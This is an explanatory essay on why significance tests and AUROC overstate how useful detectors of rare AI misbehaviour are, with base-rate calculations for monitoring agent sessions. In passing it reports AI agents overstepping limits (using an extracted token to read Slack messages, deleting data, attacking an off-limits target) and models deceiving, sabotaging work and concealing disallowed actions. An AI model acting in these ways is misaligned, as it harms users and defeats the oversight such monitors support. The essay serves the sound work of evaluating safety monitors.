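# Statistical Significance and Practical Usefulness in Detectors of Rare AI Behaviour

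## Detectors, scores and rare behaviours

Companies increasingly use language models as agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps by running code, reading files, browsing the web or sending messages. Now and then an agent deceives its user or does something nobody authorised. People cannot read millions of sessions to find this behaviour, so developers and researchers build detectors. A detector is any program that gives each case a score for how likely it is to contain the behaviour. A person, or a slower and more thorough program, then reviews the cases with high scores. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company now monitors all external use of its GPT-6 Astra model that involves tools, looking for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developer and the user intended.

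The behaviours are mostly rare in ordinary use, so a detector that does well in tests can still produce more false alarms than correct detections. If one session in a thousand is bad, a detector that wrongly flags one good session in a hundred raises about ten false alarms for every bad session that occurs.

### What the detectors look for

Most of this work concerns deception, sabotage, prompt injection and hijacking. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. For example, a model might claim to have finished a task that it never finished. In sabotage, a model spoils work on purpose, such as by falsifying the data labels in a research project. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or an e-mail that the agent is likely to read. If the agent follows them, the attacker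 has hijacked it.

Unauthorised actions are more mundane, and OpenAI attributes them mostly to overeagerness and a permissive reading of instructions. In one case from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a user asked the model to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret token in the settings of a running service and used it to read Slack messages as that service. The user had not clearly given permission to extract a credential. Reasonable people could disagree about how bad this is, so every count of such cases depends partly on the judgement of whoever does the counting.

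### Three kinds of detector

An activation probe is a small classifier that turns a language model's activations into a score. Activations are the long list of numbers the model computes at each token (a word or a piece of one) as it processes text, and the probe is often just a weighted sum of them. It can score every token, and the researcher then averages the scores or takes the largest to get one score for the reply.

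Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples of an agent's observable behaviour. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained several to recognise hijacked agents. One gives each session a single score. It uses the number of calls to each tool and ten other features of the agent's behaviour, such as session length and the share of calls that write rather than read.

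A model judge is a language model instructed to read a transcript and rate or flag it. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), the judge sees one reply at a time, including the reasoning and final answer, along with the question and a reference answer. Under its strict instructions, a false statement does not count as deception by itself, and neither does reasoning that considers deception and then rejects it. The judge must not flag a reply if an innocent explanation is also plausible. A more lenient rule would turn some of the same replies from negatives into positives, so any claim that a behaviour is rare depends on the rule used to flag it.

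When most answers are "no", detectors of different kinds can agree on almost every case and still differ on the ones that matter. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compares a deception probe with judges that read the model's reasoning, alone or together with its reply. On Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a judge running on GPT-4.1 Nano had an F1 score of zero. F1 combines precision and recall (defined below) and is zero when a detector catches nothing it should. The judge's verdicts still matched the probe's on about 93% of cases, presumably because both left most cases unflagged.

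A detector's error rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured per step or per session. AlignmentCheck, one of the judges that Abbasi and colleagues tested, assesses at each step whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. Its released rule flags the whole session if any step is flagged. Suppose such a judge wrongly flags one clean step in 1,000 and its errors on different steps are independent. A clean session of 50 steps then passes with probability 0.999^50, or about 0.951, so the judge flags about 4.9% of clean sessions. Errors within one session probably cluster, which would lower this figure, but the error rate per session can still be much higher than 0.1%.

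### Four counts and one ranking

A hypothetical company has 1,000,000 agent sessions, of which 1,000 contain the behaviour. Those 1,000 are the positives and the other 999,000 are the negatives. The base rate, the share of all cases that are positive, is 0.1%. The company wants to catch 80% of the positives, and its detector can do that while flagging 1% of the negatives.

| | Positive sessions | Negative sessions | Total |
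| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Detector flags the session | 800 | 9,990 | 10,790 |
| Detector does not flag it | 200 | 989,010 | 989,210 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The other definitions follow from the table:

- Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of positives that the detector flags: 800 / 1,000 = 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags: 9,990 / 999,000 = 1%.
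- Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are positive: 800 / 10,790 = 7.4%.

Recall and the false-positive rate each use numbers from only one column of the table. Precision uses a row, which includes both columns, so it depends on how many actual positives and negatives there are. This company's alerts include about 12 false ones for every true one.

Accuracy, the share of sessions that the detector gets right, is close to useless here. The detector in the table is right on 98.98% of sessions, while a program that never flags anything is right on 99.9%.

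The company picks a threshold, and the detector flags every session that scores at or above it. A lower threshold flags more positives but also more negatives. Each threshold gives one pair of recall and false-positive rate, called an operating point, and the table describes one operating point. If a judge answers only yes or no, the company can't choose a threshold.

To grade a detector without choosing a threshold, researchers usually use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly drawn positive outscores a randomly drawn negative, with ties counting half. Suppose two positives score 0.9 and 0.4, and three negatives score 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Of the six positive-negative pairs, the positive scores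 higher in five and ties in one, so the AUROC is 5.5 / 6, or about 0.92. A detector with no information gets 0.5, and one that ranks every positive above every negative gets 1. The AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so copying every negative a hundred times would leave it unchanged.

### How rare the behaviours are

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents that its own staff use. Out of tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's steps), about 1,000 raised alerts of moderate severity, or fewer than one per 10,000. Many of those alerts came from red-teaming, in which people provoke bad behaviour on purpose.

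It would be a mistake to read this as a base rate. The share of cases that raise an alert is

alert rate = recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate).

For the company in the table, the alert rate is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999 = 0.0108, more than ten times the rate of the behaviour. Alerts can also undercount the behaviour. A very strict detector with no false alarms and a recall of 10% would raise 100 alerts on the same million sessions, a tenth of the actual number of positives. Red-teaming distorts the count further by adding positives that ordinary use would not have produced. Estimating the base rate from alerts requires the recall and the false-positive rate on the same traffic, and both are hard to measure when the behaviour is rare.

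The best measurement so far comes from a simulation in the Astra system card. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had a model generate a new last turn while another model simulated the tool responses. A model judge then rated the new turn for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73 (0.135%). The 0.1% rate for the company in the table is between these two rates.

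This is better than a raw alert count because the number of tasks is exact, both models faced the same tasks, and nobody chose them to provoke misbehaviour. But the flags still come from a judge, and a judge that wrongly flagged one clean task in 1,600 would produce about 34 flags from traffic with no misbehaviour. OpenAI's published examples, including the Slack token, suggest that at least some of the flags caught real misbehaviour. By contrast, OpenAI says that only false positives and synthetic tests of the monitor have ever triggered Level 4, which is for behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan.

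The apparent frequency also depends on which severity levels count as positive. Flags at level 1 or 2, for things like overstated confidence, appeared on 13.62% of Astra's tasks, and counting them as positives raises the apparent frequency more than 200-fold.

Borderline cases make the count less certain even at a fixed level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a level-3 rate of 0.01% from a similar exercise. OpenAI also checked the judge against real transcripts labelled by its staff, and its recall was 97.6% on 21 clear level-3 cases but 69% on 63 borderline ones. Borderline cases probably outnumber clear ones in real traffic. If so, the flag rate depends about as much on how the judge classifies borderline cases as on how the model behaves.

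Milder deception is more common. For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI had a judge read the reasoning behind replies in a representative set of conversations. The judge flagged about 4.8% of replies from o3 and 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking, the company's reasoning models at the time. On a separate labelled set, it had an estimated precision of 81% and a recall of 84%, but its precision in real traffic may have differed.

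The judge's precision on real traffic could be quite different from the 81% measured on the labelled set. Suppose that set held 100 deceptive and 100 honest conversations. If the judge caught 84 of the deceptive ones with 81% precision, it also wrongly flagged about 20 of the honest ones. At that 20% false-positive rate, it would have flagged around a fifth of real traffic, but it flagged only 2.1%. So either the labelled set contained far fewer deceptive conversations than honest ones, or its honest conversations were harder to judge than ordinary ones.

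Rates of misbehaviour vary widely across settings. In the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic reports that in under 0.001% of interactions in internal testing, earlier versions of the model took actions they appeared to recognise as disallowed and then tried to conceal them. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) studies a simulated market in which agents e-mail each other. Three judges flagged 10.4%, 11.5% and 12.6% of the e-mails as misaligned, and 16.6% were flagged by at least one judge. All three found less misalignment than a human reader did, though that check used only 50 e-mails and a single annotator, who had also written the labelling rules. A detector's user therefore has to find out whether misbehaviour is rare in their own setting.

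### Why test sets look different

Researchers seldom test detectors at such low base rates because a random sample of 2,000 sessions at a base rate of 0.1% contains about two positives, far too few to measure recall. Instead, they collect positives or provoke them. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on deliberately difficult hacking exercises with a planted target that was off limits. At maximum reasoning effort and without its usual safeguards, the model mounted a substantial attack on that target 55.4% of the time. The same model's coding tasks drew serious flags 0.135% of the time. In the eleven evaluations of agent detectors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples.

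This change of proportions alters precision, but recall and the false-positive rate stay the same as long as the positives and negatives in the test resemble the ones the detector will meet in use. On a test set of 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, with the same threshold as before, the company's detector flags 800 of the positives and 10 of the negatives. Its precision is 98.8% on this test set, compared with 7.4% on the million real sessions.

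Both figures are correct, but anyone who sees only the first will expect nearly every alarm to be right. What must we know about the detector and the sessions it will monitor to tell whether a good test result means a usable alarm?

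## What a significant p-value shows about a detector

A researcher with a labelled test set usually checks first whether the detector does better than chance. The standard tool is a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the detector had no information. By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 5%. A tiny p-value is good evidence that the detector responds to something that differs between positives and negatives. The detector may still be nearly useless as an alarm, however, and some useful detectors fail to reach significance.

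### The null hypothesis and the rank test

To compute a p-value, the researcher has to define "no information" exactly. The usual choice is the null hypothesis that the scores of positives and negatives come from the same distribution. If that is true, a session's score doesn't help predict whether the session contains the behaviour.

The Mann-Whitney rank test checks this hypothesis using only the order of the scores. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) describes pooling the scores from both groups, ranking them from lowest to highest and adding up the ranks of the positives. With n₁ positives, the smallest possible sum is n₁(n₁ + 1)/2. Subtracting this from the actual sum gives U, the number of positive-negative pairs in which the positive scores higher, with ties counting half. With n₀ negatives, there are n₁ · n₀ pairs in total, so U / (n₁ · n₀) is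 the AUROC. The rank test therefore also tests whether the AUROC is further from 0.5 than chance would explain.

On a very small test set, one can find the p-value by counting. The five cases that illustrated the AUROC earlier (positives at 0.9 and 0.4, negatives at 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1) had an AUROC of 0.92. There are ten ways to choose which two of the five scores belong to the positives, and under the null hypothesis all ten are equally likely. Two of them (0.9 with either of the 0.4s) give an AUROC of 0.92, and none gives a higher one. Counting only results in the detector's favour, the p-value is 2/10 = 0.2, which is far from significant even though the detector ranks the cases almost perfectly.

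For larger test sets, the AUROC under the null hypothesis follows roughly a normal distribution around 0.5. If no scores are tied, its standard error is

SE₀ = √[(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 · n₁ · n₀)],

the square root of the variance given in *Stable Feature Selection with Applications to MALDI Imaging Mass Spectrometry Data* (2020). Ties make the true standard error smaller. If 90% of all cases share a single score, as can happen with a model judge that rates almost everything zero, it is only about half of what the formula gives, and the researcher needs the tie-corrected version that most statistical software uses.

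### Why the p-value shrinks while the detector stays the same

Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.70 on 200 positives and 200 negatives. The standard error is √(401 / 480,000) = 0.029, so the result is 0.20 / 0.029 = 6.9 standard errors above 0.5. The two-sided p-value, which counts equally extreme results in either direction, is about 5 × 10⁻¹².

Few findings in any field have a p-value that small. Yet at 80% recall on the company's million sessions, this detector would raise about 670 false alarms for every true one. This estimate assumes that both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation.

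The p-value is so small because it depends on the size of the test set as well as on the detector. With n positives and n negatives, the standard error is about 1/√(6n), so the distance from 0.5 in standard errors is about (AUROC − 0.5) · √(6n). Collecting more cases increases that distance without limit, even though the detector ranks sessions no better than before. For a measured AUROC of 0.70:

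| Positives and negatives, each | Standard error under the null | Distance from 0.5 in standard errors | Two-sided p-value |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 20 | 0.092 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.058 | 3.4 | 0.0006 |
| 200 | 0.029 | 6.9 | 5 × 10⁻¹² |
| 2,000 | 0.009 | 21.9 | below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

With enough data, almost any difference becomes significant. An AUROC of 0.52 is barely better than a coin toss, but on 10,000 positives and 10,000 negatives it has a p-value of about 10⁻⁶. *Forecasting individual breast cancer risk using plasma metabolomics and biocontours* reports a p-value of 0.00001 for years of hormone replacement therapy, an established risk factor for breast cancer, in a fairly large sample. Yet a classifier that uses only this variable puts 42% of the women in the wrong group, which is close to random assignment.

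A confidence interval for the AUROC is more informative than the p-value because it gives the size of the effect. It needs a different standard error because, as *Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics* (2017) explains, the variance depends on the data once the true AUROC is not 0.5, and the null formula no longer applies. A common approximation gives a standard error of 0.026 for the detector above, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.75. More data would narrow the interval around the true value, but every value in the current range is far too low for an alarm at a base rate of 0.1%.

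The p-value can also be much too small if the cases are not independent. Researchers often run an agent on the same task several times. Suppose the 200 positives and the 200 negatives each consist of ten runs on each of 20 tasks, and runs of the same task get nearly identical scores. Then the test set holds about as much information as 20 positives and 20 negatives, and the correct p-value is about 0.03 instead of 5 × 10⁻¹². *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) guards against this by treating ten attempts at one task as a single unit when setting thresholds.

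### When the rank test misses a useful detector

Suppose a researcher has only four positives and 1,000 negatives. The detector ranks two of the positives above every negative and the other two above exactly half of them. The AUROC is the average fraction of negatives ranked below each positive, so it is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.75.

The standard error under the null is √(1,005 / 48,000) = 0.145. The result is 1.73 standard errors from 0.5, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.08, so it is not significant at the usual 5% level. Adding more negatives would barely reduce the standard error, because when negatives far outnumber positives it is close to 1/√(12 · n₁), which depends only on the number of positives, n₁.

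But the researcher could instead have tested how likely it is that positives take both of the top two places by luck. With four positives among 1,004 cases, the chance that a positive takes the top place is 4/1,004, and the chance that another takes the next is 3/1,003, so the chance of both is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. The same ranking has a p-value of 0.08 on one test and about 0.00001 on the other.

The results differ because the rank test counts every positive-negative pair equally, so the two positives in the middle weaken the result from the two at the top. The top-two test counts only the first two places. This is closer to what matters for an alarm, because nobody reviews the sessions in the middle of the ranking. However, the researcher has to choose the number of places before seeing the scores, or correct for all the numbers they might have chosen.

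This detector would probably make a better alarm than the one with a p-value of 5 × 10⁻¹². On this test set, a threshold just above the highest-scoring negative catches half the positives with no false alarms, though I wouldn't rely too heavily on that result.

A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would have a 37% chance of producing no false positives on 1,000 negatives. At a base rate of 0.1% and a recall of 50%, two thirds of its alerts would be false.

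In a more extreme case, the rank test fails however much data the researcher collects. A model judge might give blatant sabotage the highest scores, but mistake well-hidden sabotage for unusually careful work and give it the lowest. If half the positives score above every negative and half score below, the AUROC is exactly 0.5. *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* (2025) notes that the test detects any departure from an AUROC of 0.5, and here there is none. When negatives far outnumber positives, the test is significant at the 5% level only about a quarter of the time, even with thousands of positives. Yet a threshold above all the negatives would catch half the sabotage with no false alarms.

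### The missing premise

The argument from significance to usefulness seldom appears in full. Written out, it goes roughly like this:

1. On the test set, the detector's AUROC is well above 0.5, with a very small p-value.
2. If positives and negatives had the same score distribution, such a result would be very unlikely.
3. So positives and negatives probably have different score distributions.
4. If the distributions differ, some threshold catches enough positives with few enough false alarms.
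5. So the detector is useful as an alarm.

The first three steps are sound if the cases are independent and the researcher has tried only one detector. The fourth step, which people usually leave unstated, is false. The detector with an AUROC of 0.70 satisfies the first three, but every threshold that catches 80% of the positives produces too many false alarms.

A sound argument needs a different fourth premise. It must state the detector's recall and false-positive rate at a particular threshold, measured on cases like those the detector will be used on, and combine them with the base rate to show that enough of the alerts will be correct. The p-value from the rank test contains none of these quantities.

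A researcher can still use a significance test by choosing a more demanding null hypothesis. *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* derives the test for any null AUROC, such as 0.95, not only 0.5. Better still, the null could be that the false-positive rate at the chosen threshold is above the highest rate the company can accept. Rejecting that hypothesis would be direct evidence that the detector's false-positive rate is acceptable.

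A p-value of 5 × 10⁻¹² is the chance that a detector with no information would produce a test result at least this good. Readers can also easily mistake it for the chance that a flagged session is innocent, which is above 99% for this detector.

### The same mistake in medicine

Medical researchers met this problem decades ago, when they tried to turn risk factors into diagnostic tests. They often measure a risk factor by its odds ratio. For a detector, this is the odds that it flags a positive divided by the odds that it flags a negative:

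odds ratio = [recall / (1 − recall)] × [(1 − false-positive rate) / false-positive rate].

Pepe, Janes and colleagues showed in *Limitations of the Odds Ratio* (2005) that an odds ratio of 3, which epidemiologists consider strong, is of little use for classifying individuals. At a false-positive rate of 10%, it corresponds to a recall of only 25%, since (0.25 / 0.75) × (0.9 / 0.1) = 3. Raising the recall to 80% at the same false-positive rate requires an odds ratio of 4 × 9 = 36. The company's detector, with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, has an odds ratio of 4 × 99 = 396, but only 7.4% of its alerts are correct.

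An odds ratio of 3 is nevertheless easy to establish. If a detector flags 50 of 200 positives and 20 of 200 negatives, the p-value for the difference is about 0.00008.

Two detectors can also have the same odds ratio but raise different numbers of false alarms. In a constructed example from Pepe and colleagues, a marker has an odds ratio of about 507 in both men and women. In men, it catches 97% of cases with a false-positive rate of 6%. In women, it catches 94% with a false-positive rate of 3%. For screening healthy people, the marker is clearly better in women, because it raises half as many false alarms and misses only slightly more cases.

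Significance can mislead in the same way when someone adds a new detector to an existing one. Pepe and colleagues studied two blood markers for pancreatic cancer, CA-19-9 and CA-125. After accounting for CA-19-9, CA-125 still had a significant association with the disease (p = 0.002). But at a false-positive rate of 5%, CA-19-9 alone caught 68% of cases and the two together caught 71%. A company that adds an activation probe to its model judge could also find a significant association but little gain in recall, so it should compare recall at a fixed false-positive rate with and without the probe.

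Genetics has supplied more extreme p-values. Jakobsdottir, Gorin and colleagues (2009), in *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies*, collected gene variants with strong links to common diseases and worked out how well they separate patients from healthy people:

| Disease | Variants in the model | Smallest p-value of any variant | AUROC of the model |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Type 2 diabetes | 12 | 10⁻³⁴ | 0.64 |
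| Crohn's disease | 5 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.66 |
| Prostate cancer | 2 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.56 |
| Age-related macular degeneration | 3 | 10⁻¹³ | 0.79 |

The p-values are for single variants and the AUROCs are for whole models, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. Still, the disease with by far the smallest p-value has one of the weaker models, and the best model is for the disease with the largest p-value in the table. Even that model is a poor test. It flags about 74% of people with macular degeneration, but also 31% of people without it. Among people aged 80 and over, about 15% have the disease, and 30% of those flagged have it. Among people aged 40 and over, about 1.5% have the disease, and only 3% of those flagged have it. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 0.24%.

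In *Why significant variables aren't automatically good predictors*, Lo, Chernoff and colleagues (2015) examine why finding more significant variables often fails to improve predictions. They argue that significance and predictive power depend on different properties of the underlying distributions. They also show that highly predictive variables need not look highly significant, so a researcher who keeps only the most significant ones may throw out the best predictors. On a much-studied set of breast cancer data, a method that doesn't select variables by significance cut the classification error from 30% to 8%. This one data set doesn't show how often the problem is this severe, but anyone who picks a detector's features by their p-values also risks discarding the best ones.

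### Where significance is the right standard

Many researchers train probes to learn whether a model's activations carry any information about a behaviour, not to build an alarm. They might ask, for instance, whether the model internally distinguishes its honest answers from its deceptive ones. A weak probe can be enough to show that it does. An AUROC of 0.60 on 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives has a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴, and it would be unreasonable to dismiss that finding because the probe would raise too many false alarms in deployment. A later probe might use the same information to detect the behaviour much more accurately.

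The medical critics accept this too. Jakobsdottir and colleagues call strong associations very valuable for forming hypotheses about the causes of disease. Pepe and colleagues point out that a factor which triples the risk of a disease can identify a group worth targeting for prevention, or make a clinical trial more efficient, even if it predicts very poorly who will fall ill.

For claims about a model's activations, however, an AUROC of 0.5 is usually too easy a baseline. Deceptive and honest examples in a test set often differ in topic, length or wording, and even a network with random weights preserves much of that information in its activations. A probe on such a network may beat chance even though the network has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends running the same analysis on a network with the same architecture and random weights.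 For probes, this comparison removes some false discoveries and substantially reduces the effect sizes in standard analyses.

Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.80 on the trained model, and the researcher repeats the whole procedure on 99 networks with different random weights. If their AUROCs range from 0.70 to 0.78, none matches the trained model, and the p-value is 1/100. This p-value is much less impressive than the one against an AUROC of 0.5 would be, but it is evidence that training made a difference. If a third of the random networks instead reach 0.80, the researcher has no good evidence that the trained model represents deception, however small the p-value against 0.5.

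Even a significant result against random weights doesn't show that the activations contain information unavailable to a reader of the text. A model normally computes its activations from its input by a fixed procedure. Gao proves that such activations can't add information about the behaviour for someone who already has everything used to compute them. They may still make the information much easier to extract.

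Gao separates three claims that need increasing amounts of evidence. To claim that a simple probe can read a property from the activations, a researcher must show that the probe ranks held-out cases well. To claim that the activations help with prediction, the researcher must also show that the probe improves on a strong detector that uses only the observable text at the same point in the task. To claim that the probe works as an alarm, the researcher must fix a threshold in advance on separate data, measure the error rates at that threshold, have enough positives, and check that the threshold carries over to new cases.

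None of the four settings in Gao's study met the standard for an alarm. In one of them, the prompt-injection benchmark AgentDojo, a probe had an AUROC of 0.922 at predicting whether the agent would carry out the attacker's goal. At a threshold set to allow false alarms on 5% of cases, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out that goal. Gao had required at least 40 such cases and so treats the evidence as insufficient. But if the cases are independent, a probe with a true recall above 8% would miss all 38 less than 5% of the time.

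## From AUROC to precision at a target recall

Gao's AgentDojo probe could have a high AUROC and still catch no attacks at its chosen threshold, because AUROC averages over all thresholds and an alarm uses only one. Calculating what share of alerts will be correct requires the base rate and a point on the ROC curve, and AUROC provides neither.

### How the ROC curve works

A researcher can draw an ROC curve by sorting the test cases from the highest score to the lowest and going down the list. The curve starts at the bottom left corner of a square, where the detector flags nothing, and ends at the top right corner, where it flags everything. Each positive moves the curve up by 1/n₁ and each negative moves it right by 1/n₀, where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positives and negatives. The curve's height at any point is the recall, and its distance from the left edge is the false-positive rate.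 The curve for a detector with no information roughly follows the diagonal, while the curve for a perfect detector goes straight up the left edge and then across the top.

Drawing the curve this way shows why the AUROC is the same at every base rate. If the researcher collects ten times as many negatives from the same source, each step to the right is a tenth as long, but there are ten times as many steps, so the curve keeps its shape. Williams (2021), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, notes that this is exact only for the whole population, and that curves from finite samples vary a little.

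The extra negatives do have to come from the same source. If the researcher adds authorised security work, which can look a lot like an attack, the AUROC will probably fall because the new negatives are harder to classify. This would happen even if she removed enough easy negatives to keep the base rate fixed.

An ROC curve is the same at every base rate, so it contains no information about how rare the behaviour is. Brabec and Machlica (2018) point out in *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* that computing precision from an ROC curve also requires the ratio of positives to negatives.

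### The false-positive rate a company can afford

Suppose a company has N sessions and the base rate is π. Then πN sessions are positive and (1 − π)N are negative. The detector flags recall · πN of the positives and FPR · (1 − π)N of the negatives, where FPR is the false-positive rate. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, and N cancels:

precision = π · recall / (π · recall + (1 − π) · FPR).

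For the company in the running example, this gives 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.00999) = 7.4%, as in the table of counts.

Dividing the correct flags by the false ones gives a simpler version:

precision / (1 − precision) = [π / (1 − π)] × [recall / FPR].

The left side is the number of correct alerts per false alert. The detector affects it only through the ratio of recall to false-positive rate. At a base rate of 0.1%, there are 999 negatives for every positive, so this ratio must be 999 for half of the alerts to be correct. The company's detector has a ratio of 80.

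Solving for the false-positive rate shows how many errors a given precision allows:

FPR = [π / (1 − π)] × recall × (1 − precision) / precision.

At 80% recall, the company's detector catches 800 positives in a million sessions. The rest is a matter of how many false alerts it may add to them:

| Precision wanted | False alerts allowed per million sessions | Highest false-positive rate |
| ---: | ---: | ---: |
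| 10% | 7,200 | 0.72% |
| 50% | 800 | 0.080% |
| 80% | 200 | 0.020% |
| 90% | 89 | 0.009% |
| 99% | 8 | 0.0008% |

Half of a detector's alerts are correct when its false-positive rate is about equal to the base rate times the recall. In Brabec and Machlica's example, a detector with perfect recall and a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of 50% when there is one positive per hundred negatives.

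Raising recall improves precision much less than reducing false alarms does. If the company's detector caught every positive and still flagged 1% of negatives, its precision would rise from 7.4% to 9.1%. If it kept its recall of 80% but flagged only 0.1% of negatives, its precision would be 44%.

None of this is visible on an ordinary ROC plot. On a plot 10 centimetres wide, the operating points with 80% recall and at least 50% precision lie within 0.08 millimetres of the left edge, which is less than the thickness of the printed line.

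### Axelsson on intrusion detection

The classic statement of this problem comes from computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical network with a few tens of workstations that writes a million log records a day. The network suffers two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million, a fiftieth of the rate in the running example.

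If a detector on this network catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one in every 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of its alarms are correct. With a more realistic recall of 70%, its precision is still 58%. But if it wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless records, its precision is only 2% even with perfect recall.

Axelsson also considered how people would respond to false alarms. He grouped the log into 100,000 events of ten records each and calculated that a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 means about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. One security officer could in theory check them all, but Axelsson expected that at that rate nobody would care when the alarm went off. He relied on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills, which seemed to show that most people stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time. He acknowledged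 that no one had yet run such experiments in computer security.

He then compared published test results with what his network would need, a recall of 70% at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. Several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, and some of these did not reach 70% recall either. He estimated that between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would have been correct. A few other detectors came close to the requirement. Where a test reported a range of results, Axelsson used the most favourable one, so actual performance was probably worse.

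His base rate was a guess, and the choice of ten records per event was somewhat arbitrary. A different unit would change both the base rate and the false-positive rate, just as both change when one counts an agent's steps instead of its sessions. These details don't affect his main recommendation, which is to compare the number of false alarms with the expected number of intrusions rather than the number of harmless events. By that measure, the company's detector raises ten false alarms for every bad session that occurs, which is harder to overlook than a false-positive rate of 1%.

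### What an AUROC implies when scores are normal

Papers often report only an AUROC. Calculating precision from it requires an assumption about the shape of the score distributions. The usual assumption is that scores for positives and negatives are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and that the positives' mean is d standard deviations higher.

In units of the standard deviation, the difference between a random positive's score and a random negative's has a mean of d and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

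AUROC = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

To catch 80% of the positives, the company sets the threshold 0.84 standard deviations below the positives' mean, which is d − 0.84 above the negatives' mean. The false-positive rate is the share of negatives above the threshold, or Φ(0.84 − d).

For an AUROC of 0.90, d is 1.81. The false-positive rate is Φ(−0.97), or 16.6%, so the detector flags about 166,000 negatives along with its 800 positives, and its precision is 0.48%. The same calculation for other values gives:

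| AUROC | Distance d between the means | False-positive rate at 80% recall | Precision when half of all cases are positive | Precision at a base rate of 0.1% |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 54% | 60% | 0.15% |
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 36% | 69% | 0.22% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 17% | 83% | 0.48% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 6.9% | 92% | 1.2% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 0.72% | 99% | 10% |
| 0.999 | 4.37 | 0.021% | 99.97% | 79% |

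On a balanced test set, 83% of the flags from a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 are correct. In deployment, the same detector would raise about 200 false alarms for every correct flag. A detector needs an AUROC of about 0.998 to reach 50% precision there.

Most of the improvement happens in the third decimal place, which many papers leave out. An AUROC reported as 0.99 could be from 0.985 to 0.995, which under these assumptions corresponds to a precision of 6% to 24%.

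### Detectors with the same AUROC

Real scores are seldom normal with equal spreads, and other shapes can change the results completely. All five detectors in this table have an AUROC of 0.90:

| How the scores lie | Recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | Precision at 80% recall and a 0.1% base rate |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Normal, equal spread | 10% | 0.48% |
| Normal, positives spread three times as widely | 63% | 1.2% |
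| Normal, positives spread half as widely | 0.05% | 0.51% |
| 80% of positives above every negative, the rest indistinguishable from negatives | 80% | 100% |
| 10% of negatives above every positive, the rest below | 0% | 0.8% |

For the three normal cases, the AUROC is Φ(d / √(1 + s²)), where s is the positives' standard deviation divided by the negatives'. If the positives' scores vary widely, as they might when some sabotage is blatant and some is well hidden, some positives score far above nearly all negatives. If the positives are all alike, perhaps because a researcher generated them from one template, few score high enough to stand out from a large number of negatives.

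The fourth detector could be a very good alarm, like the one in the earlier example that ranked two of its four positives at the very top. The last detector ranks every positive above 90% of the negatives, but the other 10% are hard negatives that score higher than any positive. These might be legitimate security work that looks worse than real misbehaviour. The detector therefore can't catch a single positive without raising about 100,000 false alarms.

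This is also why the AgentDojo result is possible. An ROC curve can stay at zero recall up to a false-positive rate of 5%, and the area under it can still be as high as 0.95.

Brabec and Machlica plot two ROC curves for a problem with one positive per thousand negatives. One has an AUROC about 5% higher but a smaller area at the false-positive rates anyone would use. For network security, they put the highest usable rate at about one in 10,000, which makes 99.99% of the area under the curve irrelevant.

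Similarly, the company's detector needs a false-positive rate below 0.08% to reach 50% precision at 80% recall. The part of the ROC curve below that rate can contribute at most 0.0008 to the AUROC. One detector could therefore be an excellent alarm and another useless even if their AUROCs differ by only 0.001.

### Measuring only the left edge

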